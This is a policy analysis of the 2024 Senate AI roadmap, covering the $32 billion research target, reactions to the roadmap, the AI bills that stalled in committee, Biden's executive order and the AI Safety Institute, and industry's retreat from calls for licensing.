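The senators encouraged committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Once a committee had done so, it would still have to write a bill requiring the tests. In the meantime, the senators encouraged companies to test their own systems and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". Bengio and Russell had wanted developers to prove to a regulator that a system was safe. Under the roadmap, the industry would have a large say in the standard, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty.

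In the section's one real choice, which its critics mostly overlooked, the senators favored a "risk regime" based on what a system can do over experts' proposals to regulate models by size, computing power or use. Committees would update the regime as research advanced, and might use a proxy where tests could not yet measure an ability directly. This is much closer to what Altman had proposed in May 2023 than to the use-based rules that IBM and Andrew Ng preferred, and it would suit a law about pathogens or self-copying models. But the senators also wanted the regime to protect proprietary information and allow continued innovation, and they left open whether it would be binding.

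The closest thing in the roadmap to an oversight body is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which AI companies and the government would exchange information about risks. The center could be useful, but it would have no power to inspect a model or withhold permission.

Safety research did best, because it fits easily into a spending plan and nobody at the eighth forum had opposed it. But the senators left out alignment research, which Schumer had singled out in December. The roadmap lists only transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security as basic topics in trustworthy AI. The senators also set aside none of the $32 billion for safety.

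### Artificial general intelligence, between foreign rivals and space debris

The roadmap's introduction lists the risks that had brought the four senators together: changes to the workforce, questions about existing laws, shifts in national security, and AI "raising the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". The phrase next appears in the appendix, in a summary of the eighth forum. In the safeguarding section, the senators only ask committees to consider a regime that "takes into consideration short-, medium-, and long-term risks".

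The main passage on AGI is a bullet point in the national security section. The senators recognized a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose systems reaching AGI, and noted that experts do not agree on a definition. They encouraged committees to "better define AGI in consultation with experts", to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to "develop an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

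This is a sensible order of work for a legislature that knows little about a subject. The senators had convened the eighth forum to do roughly the same thing, and nearly all the guests had supplied written statements for it. The senators then passed the question on to committees without answering it, setting a deadline or naming a committee to go first.

Just before that passage, the roadmap praised the intelligence agencies for tracking AI that adversaries develop, including AGI, and encouraged legislation to strengthen and continue this work. For American developers, committees were only to explore whether the information-sharing center was needed. Yet almost everyone who had warned the Senate about losing control of AI was talking about systems that American companies might build.

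The roadmap's strongest language about danger concerns adversaries. The senators wanted a framework for deciding when an AI system, if acquired by an adversary, would pose "such a grave risk to national security" that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. They also linked AI to bioweapons and wanted to keep adversaries from obtaining what they would need to make such weapons. These are serious proposals against misuse, and some could reduce catastrophic risk, but none would help with a model that escapes from the laboratory that trained it.

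The roadmap does not use the word "extinction", but its appendix refers to "catastrophic and existential risks". Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) overstated this when it reported that the document made no mention of extinction risks. According to the appendix, guests at the eighth forum "varied substantially in their level of concern" and mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration. Schumer had gone further in his own summary on the day of the forum, which included a call to "create and enforce guardrails" on long-term risks. The appendix omits that call.

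### Where the $32 billion came from

The headline figure was three years old. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Eric Schmidt chaired, had proposed it in March 2021. As Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, explains, the commission estimated that federal agencies had spent about $1 billion on non-defense AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. It wanted Congress to double the amount five times:

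$1 billion × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = $32 billion

The commission's schedule called for $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and each year after. The $32 billion figure depends heavily on the choice to double spending each year. The commission didn't calculate it by adding up the costs of projects in the roadmap, which didn't exist yet. SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt also chairs, described the figure as a spending goal rather than an end in itself.

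The $32 billion excludes defense. The commission had a separate target for the Defense Department's AI research of $8 billion a year by 2025, according to the physics organization AIP. At the press conference for the roadmap, Schumer said he expected defense spending to be "probably about as large as the non-defense", Ambrose reported. That would have brought the total to around $64 billion.

*Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, reported at least $32 billion "over the next three years", when the roadmap's figure is "at least $32 billion per year". The three-year version is wrong even as a total for the build-up, because the commission's schedule for 2024 to 2026 adds up to $56 billion. The mistake probably goes back to how senators described the schedule. After the second forum, in October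 2023, Rounds said that AI would need $8 billion the next year, $16 billion the year after and $32 billion the year after that (Henshall, 2023), which is easy to misremember as $32 billion over three years.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding" but didn't say over what period. The emergency money was meant to cover only the gap between current spending, about $3 billion a year, and the $32 billion target, so it would have come to about $29 billion. The senators turned to emergency funding because Congress had capped ordinary spending for two years, and Ambrose thought large increases would be very difficult without some special measure.

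### The October forum had already agreed on the money

Senators had heard the $32 billion figure well before the eighth forum, which covered doomsday scenarios. A guest gave it to them at the first forum in September 2023, which Schmidt attended. It then dominated the second forum, on innovation, held on 24 October, six weeks before the eighth. Schumer told reporters that participants there wanted "at a minimum $32 billion", according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023).

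Schumer asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation needed significant federal funding. Everyone raised a hand, according to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended and spoke to Henshall. The question was an easy one for the guests, who included venture capitalists, founders and university researchers, many of them working in fields that would receive the money. Venkatasubramanian also said he was pleasantly surprised by how forcefully some of the business guests argued for regulation, so support for funding did not mean opposition to rules.

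In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, Schumer first argued for federal investment. He divided innovation into "transformational" innovation, such as new cures, and "sustainable" innovation, meaning work to limit AI's harms. He included "the risk that this technology goes off the rails altogether" among those harms.

A day later, Schumer used the same phrase to describe a danger to the AI industry instead. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan*, he told the Senate that without guardrails "the whole AI enterprise, could go off the rails". He also called $32 billion "really a floor, not a ceiling" and warned that China would set the world's values if it took the lead.

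### Praise from industry, and a shadow report

Most trade groups liked the roadmap. Victoria Espinel of the software association BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, welcomed its focus on innovation, and IBM's Arvind Krishna promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that it contained no "AI scaremongering or calls for a one-size-fits-all federal agency". *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes his statement along with about 20 others.

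The roadmap angered civil rights and consumer groups, mainly over harms that AI was already causing. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had moved the effort to regulate AI into a closed process dominated by industry. They feared that the $32 billion would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. Janet Haven, who had asked the eighth forum for mandatory testing, called the roadmap "a warmed-over white paper". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Venkatasubramanian, who had reported the unanimous vote for funding in October, said the loudest praise came from groups that benefit when Congress does nothing.

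On 20 May a coalition published what it called a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). EPIC (2024), a privacy organization in the coalition, counted 53 groups and individual advocates behind it. The coalition gathered 206 sources on AI's effects under eleven headings, including racial justice, immigration, labor, privacy, competition and climate change, and urged Congress to pass enforceable laws on all of them. It declined to analyze the roadmap in detail, arguing that this would be futile because the process behind the roadmap had served corporate interests.

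The coalition reported that 41 percent of forum guests had ties to the technology industry, but most guests had none, so the guest list alone can't explain the outcome. The roadmap's text is better evidence of industry influence, since companies would face no new duty unless a committee wrote one, while research budgets would grow about tenfold. But the industry was divided over licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had both asked the Senate for it, at least in public, while IBM and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The senators left it out of the roadmap.

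The shadow report was the largest organized protest against the roadmap, but none of its eleven headings is about catastrophic risk, and it did not call on Congress to restore what the eighth forum had requested. Yet Kak and West wanted companies to show that products are safe before releasing them, which is very close to what Bengio had proposed. A bill based on that principle could have served both groups.

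Groups concerned with catastrophe were divided. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that a year of listening had produced no draft legislation and that "the roadmap has no destination". The group had written its own model bill to create an office with the technical staff and authority to collect information about dangerous capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, called the roadmap an important step toward responsible development. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, thought the roadmap contained too much about catastrophe. He objected to the new export controls and the idea of treating AI like nuclear secrets, which he saw as measures for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

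The roadmap's treatment of liability left people on opposite sides unsatisfied. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, told Roll Call he hoped committees would give liability the attention it deserved. In *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance worried that AI companies might not get Section 230 protection, and said the roadmap gave only "lip service" to the question of who would be liable for what users make with AI tools.

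The senators' main defense was that they had never meant to write the laws themselves. Schumer told reporters that the group would "supplement, not supplant" the committees, and told the Senate, "It's the committees that do the legislating." He hoped for bills by the end of the year. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had briefed the group, had expected the roadmap to be "a guidance document" rather than regulation or legislation, she told Roll Call.

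This fairly answers the complaint that the roadmap had no bill in it. It doesn't explain why the roadmap gave the same committees a dollar figure and bill numbers for research but only questions for safety. The likelier reason is that the four senators agreed on the money and disagreed about the rules. They told Jalonick that they had sometimes differed on how to proceed and had looked for consensus.

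### How much of the money Congress provided

Almost none of the increase happened. NITRD, the federal program that adds up agencies' spending on computing research, recorded $3.12 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2023 and $2.98 billion in 2024, a fall of almost 5 percent. Only about $1.8 billion of the 2024 total was for research mainly about AI. NITRD calls these figures non-defense, but its list of agencies includes several Defense Department offices, so the civilian amount may be lower.

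| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Federal AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion requested |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion requested |

CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* put spending in 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion. That figure matches the president's request, and Congress probably provided less, because it funded much of the government that year at the previous year's levels. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* shows that the foundation, one of the main funders of academic AI research, stayed at $9.1 billion for all its subjects.

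The commission's schedule reached $32 billion in 2026, but the Trump administration asked for $2.8 billion for that year, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The administration also tried to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half. Congress refused and gave the foundation $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. That was still less than the year before. Of the five big research agencies in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, only the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health got more research money than in 2025.

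NIST did better, with its budget rising from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, including up to $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That $55 million could pay for some of the testing methods the eighth forum had wanted, but it is less than a five-hundredth of the $32 billion. The entire budgets of NIST and the National Science Foundation combined came to only $10.6 billion.

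The government did start buying much more AI, mostly for the military. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counted 254 Defense Department AI contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. In 2024 the department accounted for 95 percent of the potential value of all federal AI contracts. These contracts do not count toward the roadmap's research target, because they are purchases and their potential value is the most the government might pay.

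The shortfall hurt safety research in particular, the one major request from the eighth forum that had survived. The research program needed appropriations every year, whereas a license would have needed a new law and a modest budget, and the senators had made the program part of a funding total that Congress never came close to providing. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, but CSIS argues that companies tend to spend too little on subjects with small short-term returns, such as interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs.

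### Did the senators turn from safety to competitiveness?

The working group emphasized innovation from the start. Schumer called it the "north star" when he launched the process in June 2023. The $32 billion figure came up at the first forum and won unanimous support at the second, and senators had been discussing it for almost three months by the time they held the forum on doomsday risks. The roadmap of May 2024 does focus more on competitiveness and less on safety than the extinction statement of May 2023, but the people who had put safety first in 2023 were mostly Blumenthal, Hawley and their witnesses, and they did not write the roadmap.

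Schumer's position still weakened between December and May. In December he had talked about enforcing guardrails on long-term risks. In May he asked committees to consider a risk regime, and alignment research was no longer among the priorities. His speech presenting the roadmap mentioned displaced workers, bias, privacy, copyright and elections, but not doomsday scenarios, which he himself had put on the first list of forum topics. He said the money would "secure America's dominance in AI".

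The subject had still gained some ground since October. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Henshall that he had tried to bring up the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" at that month's innovation forum, but another guest shut him down. He said he felt as if he were in *Don't Look Up*, a film about scientists who can't get anyone to care about an approaching comet. In May, he applauded the four senators for recognizing the risks from AGI, but then qualified his praise (Tegmark, 2024, *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*).

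## How committees, floor time and executive action left the proposals without a law

The roadmap left legislation to Senate committees in May 2024, when the 118th Congress had less than eight months left. Senators had already given up on a single large AI bill. In January, Todd Young had said the Senate was pursuing a series of narrower bills instead. The Washington Times (2024) reported in April that Sam Altman had met Young and left without a clear idea of when any bill might advance.

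### Judiciary held the hearings, and Commerce had the bills

Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee, which let them question Altman under oath but gave them little control over technology law. On 14 June 2023 they introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which would have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defense against claims over generative AI. The Senate referred it the same day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to ProPublica's *S.1993*. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired that committee, and Ted Cruz of Texas was its senior Republican. As chair, Cantwell decided whether the bill got a markup.

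The licensing framework was only an outline, so the Senate had no bill to refer to a committee. A bill based on it might have had a harder time in committee, because the framework combined a new agency, private lawsuits, consumer protection and export controls. The Banking Committee normally handles export controls, and several chairs could have claimed the bill or asked for changes to it.

Schumer controlled the Senate floor as majority leader, but his working group had no jurisdiction and could not report a bill.

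Disputes over jurisdiction can stop even popular measures. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House AI task force, had repeatedly tried to get visas for foreign science students into year-end packages. According to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), he complained that questions such as who had jurisdiction got in the way of "overwhelming bipartisan support". But jurisdiction can't fully explain what happened in the Senate, because Blumenthal and Hawley could have written a licensing bill and argued about the referral afterward, and Commerce did take up AI bills in 2024.

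### One senator's objection

By December 2023, S. 1993 had spent six months in the Commerce Committee without a hearing or a markup, and Hawley tried to bypass it. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* reported rumors of two attempts to "hotline" the bill, a way of passing it if no senator objects. Opponents had time to organize, and Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a coalition's letter to Senate leaders. The coalition, which included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Chamber of Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, argued that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation.

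On 13 December, Hawley asked on the Senate floor for unanimous consent to take the bill out of the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately (Congressional Record, 2023). Hawley said the bill contained no regulation and only let parents sue AI companies on the same terms as any other business. He described a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his spouse, and another whose user had killed himself. He said technology companies had told the Judiciary Committee that Section 230 did not cover their AI products, and he proposed to test that claim.

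Cruz objected that the Commerce Committee had not debated the bill, marked it up or heard testimony about it, and that it would hurt an industry in which America led. He did not want to unleash "trial lawyers" on all American AI startups, which had raised more than $38 billion that year, over 14 times as much as Chinese AI companies. He preferred to take Section 230 protection away from companies that censored speech. Hawley reminded him that Cruz himself had once suggested letting people sue technology companies instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate them. Cruz said he was still open to that, but in a "focused and targeted way".

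The procedural complaint was accurate but somewhat unfair to Hawley, who had no power to schedule a markup in someone else's committee. It still had some merit, because senators could have used a hearing to test Techdirt's claim that the bill was so badly drafted it would disrupt much of the internet.

Techdirt reported hearing that no Democrat was interested in objecting, so Cruz may have been the only senator who objected. Schumer could still have brought the bill to the floor by moving to proceed to it and filing for cloture, but that would have taken days of floor time. The Senate was busy that week with the annual defense bill, and had voted 85 to 15 the night before to end debate on it.

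Neither senator mentioned catastrophic risk. Hawley was defending a short bill about children and chatbots. It would have created no new agency, and supporting it did not require a belief in superhuman machines, but he still could not get a vote on it. This weakens the idea that the warning about extinction failed mainly because it sounded too strange to senators.

### Two bills that passed committee

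John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican whip, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) on 15 November 2023, with Amy Klobuchar and six other senators. The bill would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to assess its risks and send transparency reports to the Commerce Department, according to Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023). Thune called for "basic rules of the road" that would also limit government intervention (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). The bill's duties fell on companies deploying AI, much as IBM had urged, so it offered little protection against a model that became dangerous inside a laboratory.

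The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which Cantwell and Young led, was closer to what the experts at the eighth forum had asked for. It would have formally established the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had already set up inside NIST. According to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, the institute would develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and the bill would create facilities for evaluating models with the national laboratories. The bill would not have required developers to submit anything. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill.

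Cantwell introduced the bill on 18 April 2024. The committee dropped it from a markup in May, according to DLA Piper (2024), and took it up on 31 July together with Thune's bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee approved both by voice vote, on an agenda that also covered unrelated subjects such as red snapper poaching and landslides.

Cruz used his opening statement that day to attack the warning. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he says that the existential dangers are "all theoretical" and that "we've never actually seen such damage from AI". He accused wealthy AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to win rules that would protect them from competitors, and he wanted any legislation to be "incremental and targeted". In securitization terms, he was a member of the audience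 who openly rejected the threat, and he had the procedural means to act on that rejection.

He also won an amendment to the institute bill that would bar federal agencies from requiring AI developers to design systems "in an equitable way" or assess them for unequal effects on different groups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, wrote that the amendment destroyed the bill. IT Brew (2024) reported that a committee spokesperson had told FedScoop that Cantwell accepted it because there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation". The full Senate never took up the bill, so she had no opportunity to change it on the floor.

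### The election and the last defense bill

John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had warned about the calendar minutes after Cruz blocked Hawley. The Senate faced government funding deadlines on 19 January and 2 February 2024, then one for the aviation agency on 8 March and one for a surveillance law on 19 April, none of which involved AI. Cornyn, who was making a political point against Schumer, expected this backlog to take up the first four months of the year and added that "legislating only gets harder as the election approaches".

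After the July markup the Senate left for its August recess. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), the law firm Mintz judged that the bills were unlikely to pass in the time left, and guessed that Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to legislation Congress had to pass before the end of the year. That would solve the problem of floor time, since leaders always find time for must-pass legislation such as the defense bill. But negotiators can drop any provision that might delay a must-pass bill. Cruz could be outvoted in committee, but he and a few others could get AI provisions dropped from a year-end bill just by threatening to delay it. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that he had already said he would oppose the bills unless senators amended them.

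That autumn, the technology trade group ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged congressional leaders to pass the institute bill before the Congress ended (ITI and ARI 2024). Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter of support, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored a House version with Ted Lieu, was "highly confident" that at least part of it would pass. Foster was less hopeful. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said, and neither version had dedicated funding.

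In November 2024 Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), which reported his remarks, attributes the failure more specifically to Cruz and a few other Republicans, who kept several bills with broad support in both parties out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the institute bill as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. At a markup he had proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator had supported him.

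These accounts are consistent. Republicans who would control both chambers in January had little reason to compromise in December, so nobody had much reason to overrule the holdouts. Young, himself a Republican, was frustrated, saying that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the institute bill and that he would happily rename it.

The defense bill that negotiators published on 7 December left out many of the AI measures senators had hoped to add, as K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) explains. Congress passed it on 18 December. Timelines kept by Bill Sponsor and The Lobby News show that Cantwell formally reported the two AI bills to the Senate that same day, 140 days after her committee had approved them. They went onto the calendar with 16 days left in that Congress. Mitt Romney and his colleagues also introduced their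 own bill that week, for federal oversight of extreme AI risks. Their bill and the two Cantwell reported lapsed on 3 January 2025.

The defense act mostly directs the Pentagon to use more AI. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) lists pilot programs in biotechnology and factory workflow, and a push to use AI in financial audits. One provision, however, requires a Pentagon council to identify which AI models would endanger national security if an adversary had them, and to plan how to keep adversaries from getting them. This resembles the roadmap's proposal for classifying such models, and both treat the danger as coming from whoever gets hold of the model.

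### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

Meanwhile, the White House acted without Congress. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, promised President Biden to have their AI systems tested internally and externally before release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Witnesses were asking the Senate to require roughly the same testing, but the companies' promise carried no specific penalty for breaking it.

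Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was stronger. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest new models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It gave no official the power to block a release. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute around the same time to evaluate models, study how to measure their safety and write guidelines, according to MeriTalk.

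Congress did fund the institute. In January 2024 the four senators of the working group asked appropriators for $10 million to establish it, as Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported, and NOTUS says Congress provided that amount in March. This small appropriation for work on catastrophic risk covered only one year, and no statute required the institute to exist.

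In the final weeks of the Congress, Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* had warned that without a law, the institute's scope "could shift or even be eliminated through simple department-level action". Trump repealed Biden's order as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign, and this removed the basis for the duty to report test results. His administration then turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would focus more on promoting innovation, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). R Street, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change and thought it might make the office easier for Congress to endorse. Congress still had to decide what powers the center should have.

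A statute would have protected the institute only in part. The president would still have chosen the officials above it, who could have changed its priorities, and the bill's guidelines were voluntary. But the administration could not have abolished the office or changed its legal duties without Congress. The argument over a statute was still going on in July 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called a new bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but objected that it would override state laws.

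### Did the order take pressure off Congress?

Biden's executive order may have reduced the pressure on senators to legislate. A senator who worried about dangerous models could tell voters that the government was collecting test results and had experts at work. In May 2024, Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* observed that federal AI regulation had largely been confined to the executive branch since the order and the end of the forums.

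The timing only weakly supports this argument. S. 1993 had been in the Commerce Committee for more than four months when Biden signed the order. Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework after the companies made their promises, so the promises had not satisfied them. Schumer held most of his forums after the order, including the one on doomsday scenarios, and Commerce approved its AI bills nine months after the order. The obstacles that stopped those bills, such as a crowded calendar and senators who could block a year-end deal, would have existed without it.

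The order probably did more to change what Congress tried to pass. In 2023 senators had talked about a new agency that could refuse a license, but by the end of 2024 they were trying to save an existing office that ran voluntary tests. Unlike the framework, the office gave them something definite to authorize, and companies were happy to support it. But because the office was associated with Biden, Cruz could oppose a modest bill with Republican sponsors as part of a Democratic program, and that argument became much more useful to him after the election.

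In 2023, executive action was the only route open to anyone who wanted government testing. The order took nothing away from a licensing law, which had no bill, committee or floor time. But a later president could undo most of what the order required.

### How often do AI bills fail?

Most bills in Congress fail, so the failure of a few does not show that senators were especially unwilling to act on catastrophic risk. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tried to measure how AI bills generally fare. It took 150 federal AI bills from Congress.gov, introduced between 2017 and August 2025, and sorted them by the stage at which they stopped.

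| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| Left on a calendar | 13 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Voted down or otherwise declined | 1 |
| Passed | 3 |

Fifty-nine percent of the bills stopped in committee. Three passed, and none of them was about AI safety. The study's "action rate", the share of bills that either passed or were declined, was 4.23 percent for AI bills and 6.25 percent for all bills.

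The study's categories add up to 146 bills, not 150. Four bills out of 150 is 2.7 percent, not 4.23, which would fit six out of 142 and may come from another version of the data. The categories also overlap, since every unfinished bill expires when its Congress ends, and some of the bills from 2025 were only a few months old. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation that focused on or mentioned AI in the Congress of 2019 to 2021 alone, so a list of 150 for more than eight years must use a much narrower definition or be incomplete.

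If AI bills had reached an outcome at the rate for all bills, about nine of the 150 would have done so instead of four, a small difference in absolute terms. *How Predictable is Your State* (2018), a study of how to predict legislative action, found that 23,000 of 172,000 federal bills over 15 sessions, or 13 percent, got any action on the floor, compared with an average of 41 percent across the states. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, reports that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Part of that difference is that states act on a larger share of all bills.

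Khan and his coauthors used logistic regression to estimate how a bill's features changed its odds of stalling. They included eight subject areas and four other features, among them the chamber and whether the bill had sponsors from both parties. No subject made a significant difference. The estimated odds of stalling were slightly lower than average for "Advanced AI" bills, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

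The only feature they report as significant is the number of sponsors. Bills with more sponsors tended to stall more, and they suggest that this is because a broad coalition leads to more debate. The result may not be reliable. Its p-value is 0.027, while the usual correction for testing 12 features at once requires about 0.004, though the published figure may already include that correction. Thune's bill had eight sponsors and got further than most.

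The study therefore can't show that catastrophic-risk bills did worse than other AI bills. If about 2 percent of AI bills pass, a group of 20 bills on catastrophic risk would produce 0.4 laws on average, so the most likely result is none. The licensing framework wouldn't count as a failure in such data, because nobody introduced it as a bill in that Congress.

The July 2024 markup is a better comparison because the same committee approved many AI bills on one day. Bills on research computing, AI education and outside auditing had nothing to do with extinction, but they lapsed along with the two on accountability and the institute. The Take It Down Act, against fake and non-consensual sexual images, also passed the committee that day and lapsed, but it was reintroduced and became law in May 2025. It dealt with a harm that already had victims, and Cruz, who had written it with Klobuchar, was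 by then the chairman of the Commerce Committee.

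## How companies, lobbyists and divided experts weakened the case for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman was the licensing supporters' best witness, because he ran the first company that licensing would restrict. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, that requiring government approval before companies release AI would be "disastrous". By then, opponents of licensing had found several ways to reach senators, and the experts who wanted tough rules still disagreed about which dangers those rules should address.

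### What Altman changed between 2023 and 2025

In his 2023 testimony, Altman went further than proposing a licensing agency. When Hawley asked him about a six-month pause, he answered that what mattered was safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid dangerous capabilities or only harmful acts, and Altman said both. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first raised a worry that became important later, that it might slow American industry enough for China or somebody else to make faster progress.

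Cruz called his hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he proposed to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance. At the hearing, he asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman replied that he thought it "would be disastrous" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

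Altman changed his position on prior approval. In 2023 he had requested tests that a model would have to pass before release, which are a form of prior approval. The question was loaded, and one could charitably read him as rejecting only a heavy-handed process, but he did not suggest a lighter one. His comments on China differed only in emphasis, since he had told Welch much the same thing.

Altman still supported some regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. "I think some policy is good," he added, though he had become more afraid that it could go too far. He told Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. He thought NIST standards could be helpful but weren't necessary, and he wanted the industry to work them out before the government adopted any. He also said that people board an airplane without doing the safety testing themselves. If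 anything, this supports licensing, which Smith had compared in 2023 to the certification of an airliner.

Brad Smith of Microsoft had changed his position about as much as Altman. In September 2023 he had called licensing indispensable in some high-risk cases, but now he told Cruz that the country had to be very careful to avoid "preapproval requirements", which would "really slow innovation". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD agreed with Altman. Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave complained only that a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Cruz still claimed afterward that "all four of the witnesses" had agreed that a heavy-handed approach would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. This overstated Intrator's answer, but Cruz could now quote two companies that had once asked for licenses.

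By 2025, catastrophic risk had almost disappeared from the discussion. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman's testimony left out AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. According to thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that with Terminator and Skynet to worry about, he would sleep better knowing that these witnesses were "behind the wheel".

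### Why the companies changed their message

The R Street Institute attributed the shift partly to the new administration. Trump had repealed Biden's order, and Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Similarly, thezvi guessed in a post that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

At the 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus vouched for Altman, telling senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him. In Marcus (2025), *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, he wrote that he had believed Altman at the time but probably shouldn't have. He complained that Altman had told Kennedy he had no equity in OpenAI without disclosing an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run. Marcus also said that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act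 while Altman was asking Congress for rules.

Nobody can tell from two hearings what Altman believed. The political explanation accounts for more because it also applies to Smith and other companies. Two months before the second hearing, Axios (2025) reported that top AI companies had moved from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. It would be odd for Altman's competitors to change their message at the same time if his character were the main cause.

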